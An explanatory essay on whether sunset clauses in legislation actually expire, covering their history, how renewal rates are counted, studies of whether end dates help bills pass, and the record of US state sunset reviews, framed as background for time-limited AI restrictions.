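# Do Sunset Clauses Expire? The Record of Time-Limited Laws and What It Means for AI Restrictions

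## What is a sunset clause, and what counts as expiring?

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature acts to continue it. Most statutes stay in force until the legislature repeals them, but supporters of a law with a sunset clause have to win a second vote to keep it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to tax cuts, surveillance powers, bankruptcy rules, weapons bans and the existence of whole agencies. The device is common and not new. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes an "overwhelming portion" of what the US Congress enacts as temporary.

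Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes a common assumption that sunset laws rarely expire. Anyone who proposes to restrict or pause AI development for a fixed period has to take a view on that assumption, because a temporary restriction differs from a permanent one only if it might really end. Some of the disagreement about whether sunset laws expire is factual, but a surprising amount comes from people counting different things.

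### Four kinds of expiry date

The simplest kind of sunset clause is a clause in a single statute. For example, in 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Proposals to make the ban permanent failed, and it expired in 2004.

A general sunset law puts many agencies or rules on a schedule of review and automatic termination. West Virginia University's *There Goes the Sun* uses Texas as its example. In Texas, each agency evaluates itself, a commission's staff examine it independently, the commission holds hearings and makes a recommendation, and the agency ends unless lawmakers vote to keep it. Gersen treats these laws as a branch of temporary legislation with the distinct aim of bringing bureaucracies under control.

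Legislatures can also set an end date for an agency's funding rather than for its founding statute. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for Congress's research service, McMurtry (2002) calls the termination of budget authority after a specified time perhaps the most common sunset mechanism. When that authorisation runs out, the agency still exists in law, but permission to spend money on it has ended.

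Under a conditional sunset, a law ends or continues depending on a stated test. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives the example of a law whose survival depends on an evaluation of its results. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025)
 counts a clause as conditional if a reader can't work out the exact day of expiry from the clause itself. By this test, "the end of the current parliamentary term" is conditional because an early election could move it, while "three years after promulgation" is not. Gangur cites a finding that 32.35% of Israeli sunset clauses are conditional.

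Gangur then sorts conditions by how easily the public can tell that they have been met. A law might end when parliament adopts a new banking act, which appears in the statute book, or when the official unemployment figure falls below some level, which anyone can look up. It might also depend on the price of electricity on a private exchange, though Gangur doubts that such a clause would be lawful. The most extreme example is an invented law that ends "when it becomes apparent that it is no longer in the public interest", because nobody could say who decides that or when.

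Who decides whether a law continues matters as much as the test for continuing it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) define sunset clauses as expiring either automatically or subject to the legislature's positive or negative authorisation. The White House's April 2025 executive order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, instead gave the choice to regulators, directing energy and environmental agencies to put a "Conditional Sunset Date" on many of their rules. A rule ends on that date unless the agency invites public comment on its costs and benefits and then finds an extension warranted. The agency may extend a rule any number of times, but never to a date more than five years ahead. By Gangur's test, the date is unconditional because the calendar fixes it, and only the extension is conditional.

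The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, was among the agencies covered. FERC (2025) announced one-year expiry dates for 53 regulations. *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (FERC, 2025) took effect on 5 December 2025, which set the expiry for 5 December 2026. After a significant adverse comment, FERC (2025) removed the date from one of the regulations. An agency can keep a rule by making a finding, but extending a statute would take a majority in both chambers of Congress and, usually, the president's signature. Two laws with the same expiry date can therefore have very different risks of expiring.

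### The fallback rule

The fallback rule is the law that applies if the sunset date arrives and the legislature has not voted to extend the expiring law. In 2017 Congress cut income taxes for individuals, and Underhill and Ayres count twenty-three sections of the act that lowered those taxes only until December 2025. Taxes would then go back up unless Congress acted, so a member who did nothing was helping to raise them. If the act had been permanent, doing nothing would have kept taxes low.

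Gersen observes that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in this default. The difference is large in practice because passing a law is hard. Blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new statute, so the side the default favors has an advantage.

Gersen uses a simple formula to compare the value of permanent and temporary laws. Suppose a law brings some group a benefit *v* every year, and the group values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the year before. If the law lasts forever, it is worth *v*/(1 − δ), or 20*v* when δ is 0.95. If it ends for good after five years, it is worth *v*(1 − δ⁵)/(1 − δ), or about 4.5*v*. But a five-year law that everyone expects the legislature to renew every time is worth close to 20*v*, less the cost of lobbying for each renewal. To value a temporary law, the group therefore needs to know the odds of renewal as well as the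 expiry date.

### From the army clause to Colorado

English practice offers an early model of a time-limited law, and an early warning that such a law may not be temporary in practice. From the late seventeenth century, Parliament reauthorised the standing army every year through the Mutiny Act, according to the Heritage Foundation. A document on the website of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces calls the idea of a temporary army, lasting only one year, a "fiction" that these acts kept up.

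The US Constitution, written in 1787, contains a similar limit. Congress may raise and support armies, but may not appropriate money for them for longer than two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* traces the rule to widespread mistrust of standing armies in peacetime. Alexander Hamilton defended it in *Federalist* 26, arguing that Congress would have to debate the army again at least every two years and vote in front of its constituents, which would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen asks why a later Congress would not simply repeal a policy that was so plainly against the public interest. Bad policy could also last longer under a temporary law, because such a law may be easier to pass or may be reviewed less carefully at each renewal.

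The two-year limit is still in the Constitution, but government lawyers have greatly narrowed what it covers. Just Security's *The Constitution’s Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* attributes the change to a three-page opinion from 1904, in which Solicitor General Henry Hoyt read the clause as applying essentially to soldiers' pay. Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* confirms that the executive branch reads the clause as permitting longer funding for equipment and supplies. In 2025 Congress appropriated $156 billion in military funding for four years.

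In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that every law and every constitution "naturally expires" after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living and no generation may bind the next. He calculated the length of a generation from a French table of mortality, using an imagined society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 348,417 people over the age of twenty-one, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

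Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws is no substitute for expiry, because majorities cannot always get their way. The people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way, so a law that must be repealed is much harder to end than one that expires. According to Gersen, Madison objected on practical grounds that generations have no clear boundaries and that the period before each expiry would bring lobbying and instability.

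Nine years later, Congress used an expiry date for a more partisan purpose in the Sedition Act. The Act made false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president a crime, with up to two years in prison. It was set to end on 3 March 1801, which Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* notes was the last day of John Adams's presidency. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Federalists and the Sedition Act* points out that Adams's party, the Federalists, tried to re-enact the law in early 1801, when it would have protected their opponents. This suggests that the date was not simply a device to keep the law out of opponents' hands, though it may look like one. The House rejected the bill by 53 votes to 49, and the law expired.

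Temporary laws stayed in ordinary use long after that, but the idea of setting end dates for whole agencies came later. William O. Douglas, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed to Franklin Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years of its creation, before the industries it regulated could capture it. By Douglas's account, Roosevelt would roar with delight and do nothing. McMurtry identifies a 1972 act as perhaps the first federal instance. It ended each government advisory committee after two years unless someone renewed it or a statute set another term. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, then refined and popularised the idea, and in 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law. By 1982, 36 states had one.

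### What can happen on the date

Legislators can do more with a time-limited law than renew it or let it expire. For example, a hypothetical ban on night flights over a city might be due to end on 31 December 2030.

| Outcome | What happens to the night-flight ban |
|---|---|
| Lapsed for good | Night flights resume and the ban never returns |
| Lapsed and revived | Flights resume in January; the legislature passes the ban again in April |
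| Renewed unchanged | The same ban runs to 2035 |
| Renewed narrower | The ban runs to 2035, for the loudest aircraft only |
| Renewed wider | The ban runs to 2035 and now covers evenings too |
| Made permanent | The legislature strikes out the end date |
| Replaced by another law | The ban ends, and a new noise statute does most of the same work |
| Lapsed on paper while its effects continued | The ban ends, but prosecutors still pursue airlines that broke it in 2029 |

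Real cases often take more than one of these routes. Gersen mentions an English statute of 1705 that first let honest bankrupts clear their debts. Parliament passed it for three years, continued it several times, and repealed it in 1732 while carrying its contents into a new act. Someone looking only at the old statute would count it as ended, even though bankrupts could still clear their debts under the new one. A US stopgap law of 1986 that made bankrupt companies keep paying their retirees' medical benefits later became permanent.

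When a law has effects after it lapses, they usually come from a transition clause, which keeps existing orders, cases or permits in force. The Sedition Act had one that let the government prosecute people after the act expired in March 1801 for anything they wrote while it was in force. The federal Bankruptcy Act of 1800 likewise allowed proceedings already under way to finish. Congress repealed that act in 1803, before its five years were up, so it should be left out of any count of what happens to laws on their expiry dates.

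Some cases call for judgement because lawmakers can narrow one power and widen another in the same bill, or pass a stopgap extension, which renews a law for days, weeks or months to buy time for negotiation. In late 2005 Congress extended the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 surveillance and security law, for three months, and in March 2006 it renewed most of them for longer. A researcher could count this as one decision to renew or two.

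### Why a single renewal rate misleads

Suppose a legislature passes a one-year law, renews it five times and then lets it lapse. The law reached six expiry dates and was renewed at five of them, so the renewal rate is 83% if we count expiry dates. If we count laws, the survival rate is 0%, because the only law lapsed. Both figures are correct, but critics of sunset clauses will tend to cite the first and defenders the second.

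Maryland's colonial legislature did almost exactly this with a temporary law on land rents, which it passed in 1717 and re-enacted repeatedly until 1733, when the lower house refused. The US law that provided for independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials, similarly began with a five-year term in 1978 and was renewed several times before it lapsed.

Pooling many laws makes the distortion worse, because a law with short terms has more expiry dates than others. Suppose a parliament renews one statute every year for twenty years, while twenty other statutes each lapse at their first expiry date. Half of the forty expiry dates end in renewal, but only one of the twenty-one laws (about 5%) is still in force.

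The renewal rate also depends on whether one counts laws or clauses. If a legislature makes eight of a security law's ten temporary powers permanent, renews one and lets one expire, a newspaper may fairly report that the law was renewed. Counted by clause, though, the renewal rate is 10%, and the more important fact is that eight powers no longer have an end date. The rate depends too on when it is measured. The invented one-year law had a renewal rate of 100% after its third renewal, and any survey that includes recent laws will contain some that have been renewed every time so far.

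Whether sunset clauses appear to expire also depends on which laws a writer chooses. Gersen remarks that controversial statutes such as the PATRIOT Act have given temporary legislation a bad name, though they make up a comparatively small part of it. Laws that are fought over every few years are easy to remember. Few people cite the early American riot acts, all of which, except Connecticut's, were temporary and lapsed after one to three years. The Israeli study that Oxford Law Blogs describes looked at temporary laws in bulk, rather than just the well-known ones, and found that most had expired. Famous cases can support either conclusion. Underhill and Ayres contrast the many tax cuts that Congress has renewed with the assault weapons ban, which supporters have tried and failed to bring back.

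## Do expiry dates make laws easier to pass?

Sponsors of a bill would usually prefer a permanent law, so when they accept an end date they normally want something in return, often votes. Underhill and Ayres explain why each side might agree. Opponents who cannot stop a bill get a second chance to fight it, with several years of evidence to use, and the law lapses if the legislature is deadlocked when the date arrives. Supporters give up some certainty, but they can hope that the law works and that people who come to rely on it will help defend it. Congress made this kind of bargain over the PATRIOT Act, and a sponsor who puts an end date in an AI bill is offering much the same one.

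A second chance to reject a law matters only if repealing the law is harder than letting it expire. Gersen recounts how members of the first US Congress argued about this when debating the Impost Act, an early revenue law. Some members thought the act didn't need an end date because a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. Madison wanted an end date, and Congress included one in the act.

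The bargain can also go badly for opponents. In 1861 South Carolina passed a temporary law that let the state requisition slaves from their owners. Gersen cites the law as a compromise. Three years later the state passed a permanent one.

### Spreading the political cost

Gersen distinguishes the political effort of enacting a law from that of maintaining it, which means defending it against repeal or amendment. A temporary law almost certainly takes less effort to enact at first, but its supporters have to get it enacted again at the end date to keep it in force.

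Suppose sponsors need 10 units of effort to pass a permanent law, or 7 units to pass a five-year version and 7 more to renew it. If they value effort in each year at 95% of effort the year before, the temporary version takes the equivalent of 12.4 units today, so the permanent law takes less effort. If they value each year's effort at 80% of the year before, the temporary version takes only 9.3. Politicians may well discount future effort that heavily, since someone else could be in office when the law comes up for renewal.

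The effort of defending a law after it passes complicates the comparison. Opponents have little reason to try to repeal a three-year law in its second year, so its supporters can defend it with little effort until the end date gets close. With a ten-year law, Gersen expects both sides to behave at first as if it were permanent. He concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws always take less effort overall. An end date does reliably shift work from the legislature that passes the law to the one that has to renew it. Gersen had only anecdotal evidence on whether opponents find temporary bills harder to stop.

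Legislatures set many end dates for reasons that have little to do with winning over opponents. Fagan, in *Law and the Limits of Government*, argues that they also use them to get more information out of lobbies. Gersen explains that this might work because legislators can punish a lobbyist who misled them the first time if the lobbyist has to come back in a few years. *Flexible law* adds that legislators who know too little about a bill may want a test period. Dorssom (2023), in *Why Do Legislatures Use Sunset Provisions*, studied the thirteen colonial and early state legislatures between 1757 and 1795 and found that they used end dates less as they became more established, with better pay, longer-serving members and more experienced leaders. That fits the test-period explanation, since experienced legislators may feel less need for a trial.

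An end date can also help a bill pass by lowering its projected cost, even if it changes no legislator's mind. Underhill and Ayres report that the projected ten-year cost of the 2017 tax cuts was $1.5 trillion with their end dates, but would have been $2.2 trillion without them. The lower figure let the bill go through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where it got no Democratic votes.

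### Do bills with end dates pass more often?

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested whether expiry dates make laws easier to pass, using a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007–2009). About 31% of the bills had some kind of time limit. Of those, 13% became law (roughly 41 of 318), compared with 5% of the rest (roughly 35 of 707).

The gap is large, but the time limits may not have caused it. Routine bills that would have passed anyway, such as those renewing a spending programme, may be more likely to have an end date, which would make end dates look more useful than they are. Fagan and Bilgel worried about the opposite problem. If sponsors tend to add end dates to bills that are in trouble, a simple comparison of bills with and without them will understate how much the dates help.

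To get around this, they used the number of children each legislator had as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects one choice (here, whether to include an end date) and has no other connection with the outcome (whether the bill passes). If legislators with larger families include end dates at a different rate, and their bills also pass at a different rate, the method attributes the difference in passage to the end dates.

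This requires two assumptions. Family size has to make a real difference to the use of end dates, perhaps because parents care more about how long a law will last. It must also have no other link to a bill's chances of passing, which is much harder to believe. Older legislators probably have more children than younger ones, and they tend to have the seniority that gets bills passed. Fagan's own thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, found that older lawmakers preferred permanent laws in bills from certain committees, so age may affect both whether a bill has an end date and whether it passes. Family size may also vary with religion, region and party, and party mattered in a Congress where Democrats controlled both chambers. A model can adjust for the differences researchers measure, but no statistical test can rule out every other link.

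Fagan and Bilgel put the average causal effect of including a sunset provision on a bill's chance of passing at "sixty percent". A relative increase of that size would raise a 5% chance to 8%. An increase of sixty percentage points would raise it to 65%, which is hard to believe when only 13% of the bills with time limits passed. Underhill and Ayres describe the effect as an increase of about 60% in the probability of passage, which better fits a relative increase. In that case, end dates would explain less than half of the gap between 5% and 13%.

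Fagan and Bilgel also estimate an effect of about 20% for bills that already include sunset provisions. Underhill and Ayres read this as the effect of adding another end date to a bill that has one. It may instead be the effect on bills whose sponsors chose an end date, since economists often report that figure alongside the average effect for all bills. If so, the end dates helped modestly, raising the share of those bills that passed from about 11% to 13%.

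Fagan's thesis, which also used 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress, reported only "qualified support" for the theory that temporary laws soften opposition, partly by giving people time to get used to a new rule. Together, these findings are fair evidence that bills with time limits passed more often in one Congress, but weaker evidence that the limits were the reason. They cannot show whose votes changed, because Fagan and Bilgel looked only at whether each bill became law.

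### Do end dates win over opponents?

Underhill and Ayres studied the question with an experiment on individual opinions. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through an Amazon site that pays people to do small online tasks. Each participant read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The researchers randomly chose whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral. Among the drug laws, the liberal one would have allowed people to use drugs legally in supervised spaces, the conservative one would have increased the penalties for possession, and the neutral one would have trained police and paramedics to respond to overdoses.

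They also randomly varied the end date. Some participants read about a law with no end date, and others about one that would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. A third group read about a law with a conditional sunset, which would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Participants then rated their support for the law from 1 to 7.

Underhill and Ayres expected end dates to increase support overall, and to do so equally among liberals and conservatives who disliked a law. Neither prediction held. The ordinary end date changed average support by −0.003 points and the conditional one by 0.056, both far too small to distinguish from zero. End dates did increase support for the conservative laws. Average support for those laws across all participants was 3.54 with no end date, 3.87 with an ordinary one and 3.92 with a conditional one.

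| Who rated which law | No end date | Five-year end date | Conditional end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal law | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative law | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

End dates made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, by a little over half a point, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises and gets nothing back. They add that conservative sponsors might gain from end dates without intending to fool anyone.

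The evidence for the rise among liberals is stronger than the evidence that conservatives' ratings did not change. Only 60 conservatives rated a liberal law with no end date, and 58 rated one with an ordinary end date. Based on the published standard errors, the true change among conservatives could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.95 points to a rise of 0.6, which would match the rise among liberals. Underhill and Ayres acknowledge that their subgroups were too small for firm conclusions and that they did not correct for running many tests.

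Compromise may not explain the pattern. Conservatives, who had nothing to concede on conservative laws, also liked those laws better with end dates, by 0.60 points when the end date was conditional, although that result was only marginally significant. Perhaps harsher penalties and work requirements seem more reasonable as a trial, whatever the reader's politics.

The timing may have mattered. In autumn 2019 Republicans held the Senate and the White House, and Democrats had only recently won back the House. Liberals may have become used to compromising, or may have expected their own party to be in charge when the laws expired. Underhill and Ayres could not test the second explanation directly, but if conservatives had expected to lose power, they should have liked conservative laws less with an end date, and they did not. Living in a state controlled by the other party made no difference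 to the results.

More importantly, members of the public may not reason like legislators, who have bargained with the other party before and have seen end dates used to hide the cost of a bill. Underhill and Ayres expect the two groups to reason alike, at least in a legislator's early years, because they share many biases. But in their own survey, end dates made no difference to how the most liberal Democrats rated conservative laws, or to how the most conservative Republicans rated liberal ones. Members of Congress may be more like those participants than like the average respondent.

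### How both findings can be true

An end date could help a bill pass even if the average opponent still opposes it, because the bill may need only a few more votes. In the experiment, the average liberal still opposed the conservative laws after the end date had raised support, but a rise of half a point could change the minds of people who were already close to the middle.

A small loss of enthusiasm among supporters also matters less in a legislature than in a survey. Liberals liked liberal laws slightly less when the laws had an ordinary end date, which lowers an average rating, but a legislator who feels the same way will probably still vote for the bill.

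The experiment also left out bargaining. Participants read a finished proposal and could not tell whether their own side had demanded the end date. A legislator who has won that concession can claim credit for it with constituents. Some bills also pass because their end dates make them look cheaper, as happened with the 2017 tax cuts. Fagan and Bilgel could therefore find a higher passage rate even if end dates did not reduce anyone's opposition.

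### Opponents have to believe in the date

An end date can win an opponent's vote only if the opponent thinks the law might end. Gersen's formula for a law's value also works for its costs. At the same 95% discount factor, a law that costs opponents *h* a year costs them 20*h* if it is permanent and about 4.52*h* if it is certain to lapse after five years. If the legislature renews the law with probability *p* each time it comes up, the expected cost is 4.52*h*/(1 − 0.774*p*), leaving aside the effort of fighting each renewal. With even odds of renewal, that is 7.4*h*, well under half the cost of a permanent law. With a 90% chance of renewal, it is 14.9*h*, so the end date removes only about a quarter of the cost.

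The odds of renewal matter just as much to supporters. If both sides agree on the odds, an expiry date that makes the law much less objectionable to opponents will also make it much less valuable to supporters. They can strike a deal more easily if opponents expect the law to lapse and supporters expect to renew it, though one side will turn out to be wrong.

Underhill and Ayres found a disagreement of this sort when they asked participants how likely Congress was to keep the law if research showed that it had failed. Among those who had read about a law with an end date, liberals averaged 2.93 out of 7 and conservatives 3.60. Conservatives may have been thinking of the repeated renewal of tax cuts. The answers do not show which group was right, and the question was only about laws that fail. But if end dates rarely take effect, liberals were giving up their opposition in exchange for very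 little, and legislators who have seen a few renewals should ask for more than an end date.

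## What happened to agencies under US state sunset laws?

Legislators who accept an end date as a concession assume that time-limited measures sometimes end, and state sunset laws provide a large test of that assumption. By early 1982, six years after Colorado passed the first such law, states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. About one in five of those with a known result ended. Most of the agencies that ended were minor licensing boards and similar bodies, and some had already stopped working.

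*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) provides most of the early evidence, collected through a questionnaire that all 35 states with sunset laws returned. Stephens wrote for Common Cause, which had promoted the laws, and the officials who replied were running the reviews, so their counts are more reliable than their opinions of how well the reviews worked.

### How a review works

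A Texas case study from the same report, preserved in the committee files of the Alaska Legislature, gives the timetable for agencies due to end on 1 September 1981. Each agency had to evaluate itself by 30 October 1979, almost two years ahead. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, a committee of mostly legislators, then had until 1 June 1980 to write their own assessment. They looked at what the agency was for, how efficiently it worked and whether it obeyed the state's open records law.

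The commission had to send its final report and draft bills to the legislature by 15 December 1980. It could recommend keeping, reorganising or abolishing an agency only if a majority of all its members agreed in a recorded vote. The legislature then decided during its 1981 session. Each agency needed its own bill, so lawmakers could not save a weak agency by bundling it with a popular one. An agency without a renewal bill was abolished on 1 September and had a year to finish its business.

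The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes much the same process today, with 134 agencies reviewed in rotation. A renewal bill must get through committee hearings and votes in both chambers, and the governor can veto it. An abolished agency may keep operating for up to a year.

Florida allowed far less time. A 1981 law required an office with no other work to close within 30 days of the expiry date and barred it from regulating anyone in the meantime. People who had paid it fees could claim a partial refund, and the state's legal department took over its court cases. Prosecutions for earlier offences could continue, as they could after the Sedition Act expired.

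In most states the legislature's own auditors or committee staff wrote the evaluations, but in seven the agency under review played a major part. A typical review took about 500 hours of staff time and cost $10,000. Stephens estimated that legislatures accepted 69% of the evaluators' recommendations on average. Officials most often blamed rejections on pressure from professional associations.

### How many agencies ended

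Stephens had outcome data for roughly 1,130 reviews. States ended the agency in 18% of them, changed it in 38%, and kept it with little or no change in 44%. Arkansas skews these figures because it reviewed 225 bodies in 1979 and 1981 and kept a very large number unchanged. Without those reviews, the share of agencies ended rises to 21% and the share kept with little or no change falls to 35%.

Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994) cites the Common Cause report for a total of 271 terminations, but the report's text gives "more than 200". The higher figure may include an estimate for reviews whose results Stephens did not know, since 18% of all 1,482 reviews is about 267, close to 271.

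Daniels also reports a later survey by Richard Kearney, who counted 325 terminations by January 1989. If both surveys counted the same way, states ended between 54 and 125 bodies in the seven years from the first survey to the second, compared with 200 or more in the first six years. The states may have dealt with the easiest cases first, and a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by the time Kearney wrote.

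*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) compiles more recent results from eleven states. Ohio accounted for more than half the reviews and three-quarters of the terminations because it examines many small boards and temporary committees.

| Where and when | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in Stephens's survey, 1977–81 | About 1,130 | More than 200 | 18% |
| Florida, 1978–80 | 62 | 13 | 21% |
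| Texas, 1979 and 1981 | 53 | 14 | 26% |
| Baugus and Bose's eleven states, 2005–14 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |

All of these shares count reviews rather than agencies, so the share of agencies that eventually end could be much higher.

### What kinds of bodies ended

Florida's first reviews ended the regulation of watchmakers, shorthand reporters, sanitarians, and yacht and ship brokers. The next round ended the boards for forestry, electronic repair and psychologists. Most states had started with licensing boards because they were small enough to practise on. Licence fees funded many of these boards, so closing them saved the state budget little.

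Some terminations only removed inactive agencies from the statute book. Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980 and found that just one was functioning. In other cases, states abolished an agency but kept the regulation. After a 2002 review, Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, because it had too few licensees to cover its costs. A new committee under the nursing board took over its work.

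Reviewers rarely considered ending a major agency. Stephens treats a public utility commission as certain to survive, and Texas officials saw no practical way to stop regulating pharmacists when every other state regulated them. New agencies also replaced old ones. By Kearney's count, Florida had ended 90 agencies since 1978 and created 104.

The termination rate therefore covers a few bodies that mattered a great deal and many that hardly mattered. A legislature that ends one in five of them might still renew nearly every law that a powerful industry or a large part of the public cares about.

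### How Florida stopped regulating trucking

Florida's trucking law was one of the most important laws to lapse. Since 1929 the state had controlled which companies could carry goods within its borders and what they could charge. By 1980 the rules covered about a fifth of Florida's trucks. A new company paid $500 to apply and had to prove that the public needed its service. Existing companies agreed on rates through industry bureaus and filed them with the state's Public Service Commission.

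The law was due to expire on 1 July 1980. To prepare, a House committee commissioned a university study, and committees in both chambers used an audit of the commission's work and held public hearings. The House committee put the burden of proof on supporters of the rules, and concluded that they had not shown the public would suffer without regulation. The Florida Trucking Association lobbied hard against complete deregulation, warning of unfair competition and worse service for small towns.

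The two chambers then passed different bills. According to the case study's timetable, the Senate bill required regulation on a "post-approval basis", while the House bill would have freed all rates on 1 January 1981. The Senate appointed negotiators to settle the differences, but the House never did. The old law lapsed on 1 July, six months before the House bill would have freed rates.

If the law had been permanent, the same failure to agree would have left all the controls in place. The failure may have been deliberate, however. According to the case study, both chambers came to want the law to expire, and the House could have sent negotiators if it wanted a deal. Either way, the expiry date let legislators deregulate trucking without agreeing on a bill. They wanted to keep the enforcement of safety rules, so they passed a bill, signed by the governor in July, that moved it to the transport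 department.

The Florida Chamber of Commerce surveyed trucking companies and members of the community about nine months later. Between 44% and 52% reported a positive effect, no more than 10% reported a negative one, and most of the rest saw no change. A federal survey in July 1981 found that new companies were entering the market and many rates were falling, but that the long-term results were uncertain. Congress was loosening the rules for trucking between states at the same time, so Florida might have deregulated trucking eventually even if its law had been permanent.

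### Texas since 1977

Texas has one of the longest continuous records. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, or 7% of the number of reviews. It abolished another 54 but transferred their functions or merged them with other bodies, for a total of 96, or 16%. The higher figure is the better measure of how often agencies were abolished, but the lower one is closer to how often regulation ended, though even that may be too high if some of the 42 were inactive.

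Both percentages include reviews that could not have ended an agency. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025), nine of the twelve bodies reviewed in 2024–25 were not subject to abolition. The commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) reports that the legislature abolished the Lottery Commission and moved its work elsewhere, and that the Ethics Commission, which was not subject to abolition, survived even though the bill on it failed.

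Lawmakers can also postpone an agency's expiration date. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have postponed several, including the Higher Education Coordinating Board's, from 2025 to 2029. Another bill, from 2025, would have moved the veterinary board's date from 2027 to 2033. A postponement can be sensible if the commission has too much work, but it lets an agency continue without the review scheduled under the sunset law.

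Texas has occasionally let an important agency expire. Baugus and Bose describe how the state's dental board lapsed after it and another board failed to reach a compromise acceptable to legislators. Texas has a dental board again today, but the lapse showed other agencies that being useful did not guarantee renewal.

### Why states gave up

Half the states in Stephens's survey complained that reviews took too much time. Alabama had the worst start. Its law required votes on about 100 named agencies and every other unit of government over four years, but didn't make clear when votes on the unnamed ones were due. In 1977 the state House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did so again in 1978. Legislators had less than a minute per agency, which was too little time to weigh the case for each.

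Lobbying weakened sunset review more in North Carolina. In 1981 its sunset commission was due to review the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions disliked its recommendations. The legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination, leaving committees to review certain boards without the threat of expiry. Legislators also said the commission cost too much and took too long.

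Colorado and Maryland faced similar complaints but kept their sunset laws. Colorado's legislators rejected repeal by two to one in 1981, lengthened the review cycle from six years to ten and dropped the longer of two audits. Florida also moved from six years to ten. Longer cycles made the reviews manageable, but agencies faced the threat of termination less often.

The public did little to counter the lobbyists. In 70% of states the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of officials said they heard only from licensed professionals. Common Cause in Texas compared campaign donations with the results of the 1979 reviews and found that legislators had adopted the fewest recommendations for the two professions that gave the most, lawyers and estate agents. The comparison covered a single year, and rich professions may have influence for reasons other than donations.

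Some states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990 even though their reviews had ended agencies. Illinois had ended 50, Arkansas 28, Rhode Island 17, New Hampshire 15 and Montana five. Together, these five states account for more than a third of the 325 terminations that Kearney counted. Kearney found that, apart from Illinois, the states that abandoned their sunset laws had weak legislatures, often with part-time members and few professional staff.

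Daniels cites earlier research that found weak legislatures had also been the most eager to adopt sunset laws, probably because they needed help overseeing the executive. The states that most wanted the reviews were therefore often the least able to carry them out. In Stephens's survey, states that spent more staff time on each review tended to end a larger share of agencies. This may be because careful reviewers find more to cut, or because states that already intend to cut devote more staff time to reviews.

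### How many states have sunset laws?

Different counts of states with sunset laws give 24, 35, 36 or 42, and each can be right. By the end of 1981, 36 states had passed a general sunset law. Stephens gives 35 because North Carolina dropped automatic termination that year, while Pennsylvania passed its first law in December. Kearney started from the same 36 and removed the twelve that had repealed or suspended their laws, leaving 24.

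Baugus and Bose used a 2010 table from the Council of State Governments, an association of state officials. It lists three states that had never had a sunset law and five that had repealed theirs, including South Carolina, which Kearney had counted among those keeping the process. Of the remaining 42, six only attached end dates to particular statutes, three had irregular reviews, and Rhode Island's programme was inactive. The other 32 had a more regular system for reviewing agencies or choosing which to review. Florida abolished its system in 2011.

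The number of states with working reviews therefore seems to have grown after 1990. Kearney counted Arkansas, Delaware, Illinois, Nebraska and Nevada as having dropped out, but they had reviews again in 2010. So did six states that had not adopted a law by 1981, including Ohio and California. Some of the change may come from looser definitions, but Nevada completed 29 reviews in 2012 and Delaware ten in 2014, so at least some states did resume reviews.

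### Does the threat work when agencies survive?

A low termination rate could mean that legislators renew agencies with little scrutiny. Fagan's thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, says that legislatures rubber-stamped most sunset legislation. The low rate could also mean that agencies do what legislators want in order to survive, in which case it would be a sign that the threat of termination works.

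Baugus and Bose argue for the second explanation. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor runs it, and over time the agency drifts towards the governor's preferences. Most state legislators work part-time and know much less about the agency than its managers do. They could threaten to cut its budget, but the agency is usually part of a larger department, and few people would believe that lawmakers would cripple the whole department to punish one office. With a sunset date, legislators can single out the agency. It closes unless they renew it, so the governor and the agency's supporters have to offer them something to keep it.

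The threat of termination works only if legislatures end agencies often enough to make it believable. Baugus and Bose think that an 11% termination rate is enough when legislatures also occasionally end a large agency, such as the Texas dental board. They support this mainly with statements from legislators and do not measure whether agencies moved closer to what legislators wanted.

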